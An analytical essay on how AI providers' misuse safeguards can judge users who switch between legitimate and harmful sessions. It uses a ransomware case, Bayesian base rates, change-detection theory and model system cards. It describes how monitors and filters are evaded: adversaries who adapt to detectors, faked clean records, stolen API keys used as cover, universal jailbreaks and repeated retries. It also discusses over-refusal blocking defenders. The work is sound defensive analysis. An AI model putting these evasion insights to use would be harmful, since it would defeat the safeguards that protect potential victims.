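# Users who are legitimate in one session and harmful in another: how AI misuse safeguards can judge them

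## What does it mean for a user's role to shift?

AI misuse safeguards are how companies try to keep people from doing harm with AI systems. They include training a model to refuse some requests, screening requests with a separate program, and having staff review accounts and ban some. All of these have to handle people who use a system for honest work at one time and for harm at another, and whose requests may look similar both times. This problem is older than AI, and a recent American criminal case illustrates it.

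In 2023 Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, a firm that companies call in after a cyberattack. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked at another firm, DigitalMint, where they negotiated for victims with ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand money to release them. That year the three men also carried out ransomware attacks themselves. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, they promised 20% of any ransom to the administrators of ALPHV BlackCat, a criminal group that supplied the software, and split the rest three ways. CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison for committing ransomware* lists five victims, including a doctor's office and a drone manufacturer. Only one of the five, a medical company, paid a ransom, which came to nearly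 $1.3 million.

A grand jury indicted Goldberg and Martin in October 2025. Both pleaded guilty in December, and each received four years in prison in the spring of 2026. Martino received 70 months in July for a wider scheme. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes how he also sold BlackCat the confidential negotiating positions of his employer's clients, whom he was supposed to represent.

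The case concerns professional skills and is not a known misuse of an AI system. But it shows that a person's occupation is weak evidence of whether they are acting legitimately, since incident responders and attackers both routinely deal with ransomware, stolen passwords and compromised servers.

### Sessions, accounts and roles

A session is one conversation with an AI system, or one run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps), and has its own context. Sessions run under an account, the identity registered with the provider. Accounts and people don't always match one to one, since colleagues may share an account, one person may hold several, and a thief may get into someone else's.

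A user's role is whether they are using the system for a legitimate or harmful purpose in a given session. A role shifts when it changes, in either direction, between sessions on the same account. Roles apply to sessions rather than people because a single label for a person would often be wrong. Goldberg used the same skills to work for a client and with BlackCat in the same year, so calling him either a "defender" or a "criminal" would have misdescribed some of that work.

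Harmful sessions are hard to spot because many harmful requests are dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

### One request and the permission behind it

Security teams often make requests like "check whether these login details still work on this server". *Remediation made simple* (2023), from the software-hosting company GitHub, explains that when a password or an access token leaks, a team's first step is probably to find out whether it is still active, because active credentials need attention before inactive ones. GitHub's *Validity checks* describes how the company automates this by sending a leaked credential to its issuer and testing whether it works, normally by the least intrusive method available.

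Criminals do much the same as defenders, since both want to know which exposed credentials still work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the Claude developer disrupted, describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They gathered exposed credentials in bulk and tested them before using or reselling them.

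Anthropic lists credential attacks as "high-risk dual use" in its published categories for the cybersecurity filters on one model, Claude Fable 5. This means that the attacks could be very harmful but are also part of security professionals' ordinary work. On this account, the harmful and legitimate cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

Authorisation depends on facts that do not appear in the words of a request. Somebody with authority over the server must have agreed to this check, by this person, for this purpose, during this period. A tester whose contract ran out on Friday no longer has permission on Monday, even if the request is worded the same way. Permission to test one server does not extend to the one beside it. Permission to look also does not cover every later use of the answer. An employee who may test leaked logins may not sell the ones that work.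 Similarly, Martino had every reason to know his clients' negotiating positions but no right to pass them on.

A user can claim a role, for example by writing "I'm on the security team". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude typically cannot verify such claims. It still allows Claude to give them weight, because they can make an innocent reading more or less likely and they shift some of the responsibility onto a person who lies. That seems reasonable for mild requests. For serious ones the claim is weak evidence, because anyone can type it. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a harmful query that opens by saying the user is testing their own system. Checks outside the conversation can require more. In-house teams that apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification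 Program* to do offensive testing, for instance, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

### Judging the request or judging the record

A safeguard that can't see whether a user has permission can still choose a sensible rule for everyone who might be asking. The constitution suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the response that works best across all of them. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most people asking are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the facts are easy to find, so answering is probably fine. When the possible harm is grave enough, Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would cause it.

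Per-request judgment means deciding from the current request and its conversation alone. The conversation can change the decision. For example, if a user asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill a relative, Anthropic wants the model to refuse and allows it to stay wary for the rest of the interaction. But per-request judgment uses no evidence from other sessions. Role shifts also complicate the exercise of imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, since one person may send it twice, for an honest purpose in March and a dishonest one in June.

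Longitudinal judgment uses what the same user, or linked accounts, did in earlier sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the threat activity the company finds falls into what it calls a gray zone, where translating a text or modifying some code could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its investigators therefore look at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Irregular also counts a user's history as evidence, and says a newcomer who immediately asks for advanced attack techniques might raise more concern than a long-standing user with a record of defensive research. That is true enough on average, but in the spring of 2023 this reasoning would have favoured Goldberg, who would have been the long-standing user.

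Either approach makes mistakes, and three measures describe them. Suppose 10,000 sessions contain the login request and 100 of them are harmful. A detector flags 80 of those 100, along with 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful sessions it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags, is 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is only 29% (80 out of 278), because harmless sessions are much more common.

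When roles shift, a detector's accuracy also depends on whether the provider counts users or sessions. Suppose a user has 50 honest sessions and one harmful session. If the provider counts users, flagging this user is correct. But if the provider then treats every session on the account as harmful, it misclassifies 50 of them.

### Five situations behind one record

A provider reviewing an account may find a series of sessions that seem honest, followed by one that seems harmful. At least five different histories can produce that record.

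| Situation | What changes | The login request in this situation |
|---|---|---|
| A person's aims change | The aim | An employee who has long checked his company's own leaked logins starts checking stolen ones |
| A person alternates between honest and harmful work | The aim, back and forth | A freelance tester checks a client's logins in the morning and a victim's in the evening |
| A person builds a clean record in order to abuse it | Only the evidence, which the user has staged | A fraudster spends weeks on harmless checks of his own server before the check he opened the account for |
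| An account passes to someone else | The person | A thief sends the request from a security firm's account |
| A person's aim was harmful throughout but became visible late | Only the evidence, which arrives late | A user has been checking stolen logins all along, and a victim's complaint now exposes it |

Of the people in the BlackCat case, Goldberg comes closest to someone whose aims changed. CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat to commit string of ransomware* reports that he allegedly told the FBI that a co-conspirator had recruited him, and that he carried out the attacks to get out of debt. If this suspect's account of himself is right, his earlier work was honest and the change can be roughly dated. An AI provider would not know about the debt, but it might see a change in his conduct, such as work on servers with no connection to his employer,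 or successful password checks after which nobody warns the owner or replaces the password. However, a tester who has just changed employers will also turn up with unfamiliar servers.

Over a shorter period, the same man looks more like someone who alternates between roles. He and Martin kept their jobs while the attacks went on, and Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Cybersecurity Staff Charged With Moonlighting as Hackers* (2025) calls this moonlighting. In a case involving AI, an attacker who used Claude to break into a software vendor claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to Anthropic, the payments of $2,000 and $5,000 came from two companies that the attacker also infiltrated and extorted. Anthropic's report also describes two advertising or marketing firms that ran covert influence campaigns alongside their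 ordinary commercial work.

When a user alternates between honest and harmful work, their record shows no lasting change, and an average over the whole record mostly measures how much honest work they do. The useful evidence is what the user is targeting in a particular job, for which client, and with whose permission. Even this evidence can be ambiguous, because a company with an open bug bounty programme invites strangers to probe its systems, so the same target can appear in both honest and harmful sessions.

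Someone who builds a clean record to hide later misuse has the same aim throughout. Anthropic documents a similar case, in which a Russian-speaking criminal used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, pass automated identity checks, and keep the verified accounts for later operations. The case shows that criminals will work to look legitimate ahead of time. It doesn't show that they have done so by using an AI system for honest work for months, because the accounts were not with an AI provider and the criminal was building up verified status more than a history of good behaviour. A record faked with little effort might be detectable because its requests belong to no real project, or because many accounts open together and behave alike, but someone who does real work for six months leaves neither sign.

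When an account changes hands, the earlier sessions were honest, but they are evidence about somebody else, which is why thieves value them. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties in 2026 used a tool that collected exposed API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to reach an AI service. The tool rotated among the keys so that the malicious traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Anthropic calls this benefit "cover", because the activity is attributed to the key's owner. In another case, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks against other organisations. Because the owner may keep working while the thief does, the account can look just like one person alternating between honest and harmful use.

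Signs that someone else is using an account concern identity more than purpose. They include a new device or location, a different language, two simultaneous streams of work, or the owner's report that a key has leaked. Selling or sharing an account is harder to detect than theft because the registered holder has no reason to complain. A provider that mistakes theft for a change in the holder's intentions will punish the victim.

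Some users never shift roles because they were harmful from the start. The conspiracy had already begun when DigitalMint hired Martin, so if he had joined it by then, there was no honest period for his employer to observe. Both firms said they dismissed the men after federal authorities alerted them, roughly two years after the attacks. AI providers face the same delay. One Claude account in the Central African Republic produced daily material for a radio station, and most of it read like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic identified the account as part of a Russian state influence operation only after a tip from outside investigators.

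Sometimes the evidence accumulates inside the service instead. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who, after its models refused direct requests, asked for pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves. The developer kept returning to the same code across conversations, which looked like sustained development rather than occasional testing, and posts in a criminal group's Telegram channel provided the remaining evidence. Such a discovery changes how the earlier sessions should be understood, because the harmless-looking pieces were part of the project from the start. A later change in a user's aim does not justify reinterpreting earlier sessions in this way. If Goldberg's account of himself is true, the clients he helped before 2023 got honest help.

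## What can be inferred when good and bad requests look the same?

A provider that receives the login request cannot see whether the user has permission, so it has to work with probabilities. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what can change the estimate. It is easiest to state in odds, meaning the chance that a session is harmful divided by the chance that it is legitimate:

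odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears in harmful sessions divided by how often it appears in legitimate ones. If it appears twice as often in harmful sessions, the ratio is 2, and seeing it doubles the odds that a session is harmful.

In the earlier example, all 10,000 sessions contain the login request and 100 are harmful, so the odds of harm start at 1 to 99. If 30% of the harmful users and 30% of the legitimate users phrase the request as "check whether these login details still work on this server", the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99. Reading the request more closely can't help, however good the reader is, because both groups use those words equally often.

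The topic of a request can still be informative. Thieves probably ask about leaked passwords more often than the average chatbot user does, so the harmful share of these sessions might be 1%, while the share across the whole service is far lower. But once the provider has accounted for the topic, the wording gives no further evidence if thieves and legitimate users phrase their requests identically.

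A ratio of exactly 1 is an idealisation, but some real requests seem to come close. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask language models about security, describes boundary cases in which attackers' and defenders' queries look superficially alike, so a model has little basis for telling them apart. If a phrase were one and a half times as common among harmful users as among legitimate ones, it would raise the probability of harm from 1% to only about 1.5%.

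Evidence from outside the request can change the probability that a user is harmful much more. Suppose the user found working passwords in an earlier session and never warned the owner, and suppose harmful users have such a history 20 times as often as legitimate ones. The odds that the user is harmful rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, which raises the probability from 1% to 17%. If legitimate testers can produce written approval from the server's owner 50 times as often as thieves can, that approval instead lowers the probability from 1% to 0.02%.

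*Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which develops a detector for abuse of AI services, calls a single transaction "almost information-free in isolation". Its detector therefore pools a user's transactions and looks for patterns, such as how refusals accumulate and how much the time between requests varies, which is much less for bots than for people. Timing should help expose a farm of automated accounts, but it would help less with a freelance tester who works at the same pace for a client and against a victim.

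Account history helps only if it differs between legitimate and harmful users. If both groups are equally likely to produce everything the provider can see, including the request, the earlier sessions and the account details, a classifier using that information must flag both at the same rate. If it catches 80% of these harmful sessions, it also flags 80% of the harmless ones, and its precision is no better than the base rate. A more capable model would not change this. A fraudster who does six months of real work before misusing an account looks the same as a legitimate user until the misuse begins. In such cases, the provider can look for new evidence, such as the owner's approval, or apply one policy to everyone with that record.

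### Rare harm and false alarms

Even when evidence helps separate harmful sessions from harmless ones, most flagged sessions can be harmless because harm is rare. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 across a service is harmful, and that a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million sessions, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 sessions. The detector therefore flags about 105 harmless sessions for each harmful one, a precision of just under 1%.

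The flag in this example is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 95. But the odds of harm started at 1 to 9,999, so the flag raises them to only about 1 to 105. Raising the recall to 100% would hardly matter, because it would add five correct flags to about 10,000 existing ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about as many harmless sessions as harmful ones among those flagged.

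In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson found the same problem in software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small network that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which appears in about ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a system that was usually wrong. He inferred this from studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants because he knew of no such experiments in computer security.

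A detector with low precision can still be useful. The one in the example narrows a million sessions down to about 10,000, which contain 95 of the 100 harmful ones. That is a good result if each flag leads to a quick second look, but a terrible one if it leads to a ban. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for users rather than sessions: acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals defeats the purpose of having them. As a compromise, it proposes a set of policies on how long to wait before responding.

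Heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. With a false positive rate of 1% per session and independent errors, an honest user with 200 sessions has an 87% chance of at least one flag. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a defence against people who copy a language model by questioning it at length, warns that error rates per query can understate this risk. The defence wrongly triggered in 21 of 500 simulated harmless sessions (4.2%), each with 50 medical queries. In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated among certain users. A penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's consent, will get many flags, while someone who uses the same service to plan lessons may never get one.

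### How long a record stays informative

A record of earlier sessions helps only if a user's role in one session, legitimate or harmful, predicts their role in the next. A two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of each role depends only on the role before it, can show how much the record helps. Before each new session, the user keeps the previous role with probability r, the role persistence. With probability 1 − r, the user picks a role afresh, and 1% of these fresh picks are harmful. The long-run share of harmful sessions is then also 1%, as among the login requests. At r = 0 every session is a fresh pick, and at r = 1 nobody ever changes role.

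Suppose the provider knows that a particular session was harmful. The chance that the user gets through the next k sessions without a fresh pick is r^k, and in that case the k-th session is certainly harmful. If there has been a fresh pick, the chance of harm is back at 1%. Adding the two cases gives

chance that the k-th later session is harmful = r^k + 0.01 × (1 − r^k) = 0.01 + 0.99 × r^k

| Role persistence | Next session | 10th session | 30th session | 100th session |
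|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| r = 0.5 | 51% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| r = 0.9 | 90% | 36% | 5% | 1% |
| r = 0.99 | 99% | 91% | 74% | 37% |

After a confirmed violation, the extra risk halves about every seven sessions at r = 0.9, and the chance of harm is below 2% after 44 sessions. At r = 0.99, the extra risk takes 69 sessions to halve. With no persistence, a confirmed violation doesn't help predict whether the next session will be harmful.

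The model measures time in sessions, not days. A programmer may go through thirty sessions in three days, while someone who logs in once a month would take two and a half years. But some causes of a role shift, such as a debt coming due or a contract ending, depend on the date. Any rule that lets a violation expire, as strikes on content platforms may, relies on a guess about how long a role persists and whether to measure that time in sessions or days.

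A known harmless session lowers the risk, but less dramatically. The chance that the k-th session after it is harmful is 0.01 × (1 − r^k). At r = 0.9, this is 0.1% for the next session, compared with 1% for a user with no history, and it rises to about 0.65% by the tenth session.

The model also implies that a thousand known harmless sessions justify no more trust than one. Only the latest known role matters, so a long-standing user is treated the same as someone whose first session was honest yesterday. Most people would disagree, and they'd be right if some users are more likely to do harm than others. Suppose that 90% of users never do harm, and that the other 10% are harmful in a tenth of their sessions, at random. The overall harmful share is again 1%. After 30 known harmless sessions, the user is very probably one of the 90%, and the chance that the next session is harmful is only about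 0.05%. A single known harmful session proves that the user belongs to the other 10%, and the chance of harm in each later session is then 10%, however much time has passed.

So the two models support opposite policies. A provider should give old violations less weight over time if everybody follows the same chain, but keep counting them if there are lasting differences between people. It is difficult to find out which model is closer to the truth, partly because a provider that bans an account after serious misuse never sees what the user would have done next.

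Both calculations assume that the provider knows what the earlier session was, but usually it has only a flag. When the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags a login request, the session has a 49% chance of being harmful. At r = 0.9, the next session has a 44% chance, about half the figure for a confirmed violation. Across the whole service, where 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, the next session after a flag has about a 0.85% chance of being harmful. A provider that treated the flag as a confirmed violation would estimate that chance at 90%, more than a hundred times too high.

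The absence of a flag can be even weaker evidence. If harmful sessions on some topic look just like legitimate ones, an unflagged session has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a hundred in a row leave the probability of misuse unchanged. An account may have a clean record only because the provider could not have detected any misuse.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

Deciding what to do with a probability requires some view of the stakes. Let B be the benefit that an honest user gets from an answer, H the harm that a malicious user does with it, and p the probability that the session is harmful. Answering brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H. The benefit is larger whenever

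p < B / (B + H)

and the provider should then allow the request. Doctors have used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic formula for the probability above which treatment is worthwhile, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer. To apply it here, read "refuse" for "treat". The benefit of treating a sick patient becomes the harm that a refusal prevents, and the harm of treating a healthy one becomes the help that an honest user loses.

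The table applies the rule to the login requests, with a 1% harmful share and r = 0.9.

| Harm relative to benefit (H/B) | Refuse above | No history (1%) | After a known harmless session (0.1%) | After a known harmful session (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| 100 | 0.99% | Refuse, narrowly | Allow | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Refuse | On the line | Refuse |

A user's history is useful only when it moves the chance of harm across the threshold for refusing a request. When the harm is 10 times the benefit, a clean record changes nothing, since the provider should allow the request anyway. After a known harmful session, the provider should refuse requests until the 24th session after it, when the chance of harm falls below 9.1% again. When the harm is 100 times the benefit, one known harmless session is enough to turn a refusal into an answer. At 1,000 times,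 even a user whose last session was certainly honest only just meets the threshold, and for graver harms no record would be good enough in this model. Anthropic's instruction to decline some requests even if only one user in a million would cause the harm amounts to treating the harm as about a million times the benefit.

The same rule can be used to decide when to act on the detector with 105 false alarms for each real one. Each session it flags has a 0.94% chance of being harmful. Blocking these sessions is a mistake if the harm is 10 times the benefit, a slight mistake at 100 times, and clearly right at 1,000 times.

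A provider can gather more evidence before deciding whether to answer or refuse. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two thresholds, and when a case falls between them, the doctor should run another test before deciding. For an AI provider, the test could be a step-up check, which requires extra proof only when an action looks risky. The check is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. Asking the user "are you authorised?" is therefore not worthwhile when thieves and testers both answer yes.

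The difficult part is estimating B and H. The estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which moves the threshold by nearly as much. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. If a provider defines a harmful session as one that led to damage, then p already reflects how often malicious users succeed, so H should be the damage from a successful attempt, not an average that includes failed ones. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh costs and benefits by judgment, without a formula. The first consideration it lists for weighing a possible harm is how likely the harm is given the plausible reasons for the request, which is the same as p here.

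### Detecting a change from weak evidence

Providers seldom get a confirmed verdict on a session. More often they see a run of slightly suspicious sessions and have to decide when it is long enough to act on. The mathematics for this came from factory inspection. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that Walter Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm the first time a measurement fell outside set limits. It used only the current measurement, much like per-request judgment, and could be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead, a method now called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

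CUSUM uses one running score that starts at zero. After each session, the provider adds the natural logarithm of that session's likelihood ratio to the score, so suspicious sessions raise it and reassuring ones lower it. If the score falls below zero, the provider resets it to zero, and if it reaches a chosen threshold, the alarm goes off. Evidence is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

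Suppose that honest users work on servers unconnected with their employer in 20% of their sessions, and harmful users in 50%. Each session with such a server adds 0.92 to a user's score, and each session without one subtracts 0.47. An honest user's score tends to fall towards zero, while a harmful user's rises by an average of 0.22 per session. With an alarm threshold of 9.2, even a user who started from zero and worked on unconnected servers in every session would not set off the alarm until the 11th.

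CUSUM never lets the score fall below zero, so years of honest sessions can't offset later misuse. A user therefore gains nothing against CUSUM by building a clean record in order to abuse it. If the safeguard instead averaged over the whole record, those honest sessions would dilute the misuse.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules of this kind are close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. The limit on their speed is approximately

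sessions until detection ≈ ln(sessions between false alarms) ÷ evidence per session

where the evidence per session is the average number of nats that a session supplies after the change. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula, rarer false alarms require the detector to accumulate more evidence before it stops, and each observation after the change supplies only so much of it.

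If the provider accepts one false alarm per 10,000 sessions, it needs about 9.2 nats of evidence (ln 10,000) to detect a change. That takes about 18 sessions at an average of 0.5 nats per session and about 184 at 0.05. If the average is zero, the change is undetectable. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the average is zero only when behaviour has exactly the same distribution before and after the change. This matches the Bayes result, since sessions with a likelihood ratio of 1 add no evidence.

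Because the formula contains a logarithm, cutting false alarms a hundredfold, from one in 10,000 sessions to one in a million, raises the delay only from 18 sessions to 28. Halving the evidence per session, however, doubles the delay. A provider would therefore usually gain more from one informative new signal, such as whether anybody changes the passwords that turn out to work, than from adjusting the threshold.

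Eighteen sessions may also be too long to wait. In the Markov model with r = 0.9, a harmful spell lasts about 10 sessions on average, so many users would return to honest work before the alarm. With r = 0.99, the average is about 100 sessions, which is long enough to detect the spell at 0.5 nats per session but not at 0.05. When behavior persists longer, old records are more informative and a detector has more time to work.

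Detecting misuse eighteen sessions later is little use if one session can do all the damage. Xie and colleagues report that Shewhart's chart, which uses only the latest observation, is the best method when the goal is instead to maximise the chance of catching a change immediately, for a given rate of false alarms. That favours judging the current session on its own evidence when a single answer could be catastrophic, and adding up evidence across sessions when the harm builds slowly, as with malware written in harmless-looking pieces.

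### Where the assumptions break

The standard calculation assumes that sessions are independent, given the user's role, and that all honest users behave alike. Neither assumption holds for specialists. A penetration tester might honestly work on unconnected servers in half of all sessions, as often as the harmful users in the example. CUSUM would treat each of those sessions as new evidence and raise an alarm after about 41 of them, even though all of them reflect one fact about the tester's job. Comparing the tester with other testers would prevent the false alarm, but it would also remove the evidence against a tester who turned to crime.

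A provider also doesn't know in advance exactly how harmful sessions will look. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes how he extended the method to a range of possible changes by using whichever one best fits the data. In theory, this version does nearly as well as the original when false alarms are rare. But it generally needs more than a single score, so the provider has to keep evidence from past sessions and reanalyze it.

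Classical change detection also assumes that a change is permanent, so it does not fit people who switch back and forth between legitimate and harmful use. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that for temporary changes it is better to maximise the chance of detection within a fixed time than to minimise the average delay. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) studies a process that oscillates between two kinds of behaviour, which is closer to two-way role shift. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a minimum detection delay for monitoring that ends after a set number of observations. A criminal who opens a new account every ten sessions may abandon each one before reaching that minimum. Linking the accounts would restore the longer record, but it could also link unrelated people.

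The assumption that fails most seriously is that users don't respond to monitoring. Axelsson noted that if a system learns each user's habits, an attacker could gradually teach it to treat an attack as normal. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that when an adversary adapts to the detector, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time between false alarms rather than to its logarithm. With one false alarm per 10,000 sessions, detection could take thousands of sessions instead of dozens. Monitoring can still be worthwhile when it fails to catch anyone, because staying close to normal behaviour may limit how much harm an adversary can do in each session. The figures of 18 and 184 sessions apply only to users who aren't trying to hide. Against those who are, a provider needs evidence that the user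 doesn't control, such as a victim's complaint or confirmation from the owner of the server.

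## How far does judging each request by itself get?

Per-request judgment treats each conversation separately, which avoids the difficulty of following a user over time. OpenAI describes such safeguards in its system cards, the testing and safety reports it publishes with new models. The company also acts against whole accounts, but most of its real-time filtering needs only the current conversation.

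### From the prompt to a blocked answer

The first layer is the model's own training. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that clearly enable harmful or unauthorised actions, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. A request to check whether some login details still work doesn't clearly enable such actions, so the model has to judge whether to help.

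Separate programs also monitor the conversation. A fast classifier checks whether the content relates to cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. It should not pass on a conversation about holiday plans, but it would send the login request to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that identifies which category in a written list of threats the response fits, if any. If the category is high-risk, the reasoner blocks the response.

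This arrangement saves computing power because the slower model reads only part of the traffic. But a harmful conversation that the classifier assigns to another topic never reaches the reasoner. If the classifier passed on 95% of harmful conversations and the reasoner caught 85% of those, the two together would catch about 81%.

In July 2026 OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each one. Anthropic also uses classifiers called probes to monitor Claude Mythos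 Preview for cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of that model's system card.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same layers for Astra, a more capable model that the company released in September. The layers cover biological and chemical risks as well as cybersecurity, but none of them can establish whether the server's owner agreed to the login check. The model computes its activations from the conversation, so those activations can't contain evidence about permission that the conversation lacks.

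### How much the filters catch

OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.6 on difficult cases, some from real traffic, some from its investigators and some synthetic. The monitor flagged 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate alongside these recall figures, so they don't show how many honest users the monitor stops.

For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on the model's answers, and 80.6% on the two combined. If the two checks missed cases independently, together they would catch about 95%. A likely explanation for the gap is that a case that looks innocent in the prompt usually looks innocent in the answer too, as one would expect with dual-use requests.

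Missing a fifth of cases may still be tolerable if a serious attack takes many steps. If each step had an independent 19.4% chance of going undetected, only 0.7% of three-step attacks would avoid being blocked. OpenAI makes a similar argument about hacking with AI agents, which takes dozens to hundreds of turns. The effort required rises rapidly if an attacker needs a new trick for every turn.

That argument fails against a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many different requests without being redesigned for each one. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed one against GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. It found more in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. In those rounds, the testers could see the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported. The institute still expected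 further testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's flagship. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra therefore still complied with 8.5%. Neither Astra figure estimates how often jailbreaks succeed in practice, because the test covered only the model's training and left out the classifiers and the reasoner. Attacker models also wrote the prompts specifically to defeat GPT models, which partly explains why the older models did badly. The improvement does seem to be more than memorisation of known tricks, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

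An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the other layers would stop some of them. But a safeguard that judges each session by itself can't take nine refusals in earlier sessions into account when it judges the tenth attempt.

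The layers can make up for each other's failures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on OpenAI's newer flagship. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening, but every version with full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark.

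### The case for starting afresh

Judging each request by itself requires no user history, so a provider can do it for first-time users and for customers whose conversations it has agreed not to store. New users and customers of five years also get the same answer to the same request, and past mistakes don't count against anyone. OpenAI partly departs from this equal treatment by applying a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers high-risk.

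A filter can also act before any harm occurs, by blocking an exploit while the model is still writing it. No one has to discover a crime first. In the BlackCat case, the employers learned of the attacks from the authorities roughly two years later.

A clean record also doesn't help anyone get past a safeguard that judges each request by itself. A fraudster's request gets the same decision after six months of honest work as it would have on the first day, and someone who steals an account doesn't benefit from its owner's record. Ignoring history also does little harm when users' roles change quickly, because old sessions are then a poor guide to what a user will do next.

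### Honest users on the wrong side of the line

Irregular argues that any refusal policy for dual-use requests will block some legitimate uses and allow some harmful ones. When the requests look identical, the provider can only choose between the two errors. Refusing all 10,000 login requests in the earlier example would stop 100 harmful sessions but also block 9,900 legitimate ones.

OpenAI's own tests show how much defensive work strict safeguards can block. The company gave Astra a range of security tasks under its default safeguards and again under Daybreak Blue, its more permissive setting for vetted defenders. Some tasks involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are working attacks that show a flaw is real and help defenders decide what to fix first. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of these by default and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, which means attacking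 a system to test its defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Since the same model completed most of the tasks under looser restrictions, the safeguards explain most of the gap.

These percentages count test tasks, so they don't show how many professionals run into refusals. But an honest tester without vetted access would face the same restrictions. Fortune reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has complained about refusals of legitimate security requests. OpenAI also warns that Astra's checks may interrupt long-running agents or work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI let users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. Retrying helps a tester whose task the weaker model can do.

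In biology, OpenAI has measured both kinds of error across several models. These tests cover the model's own responses, without the separate monitor.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Benign requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
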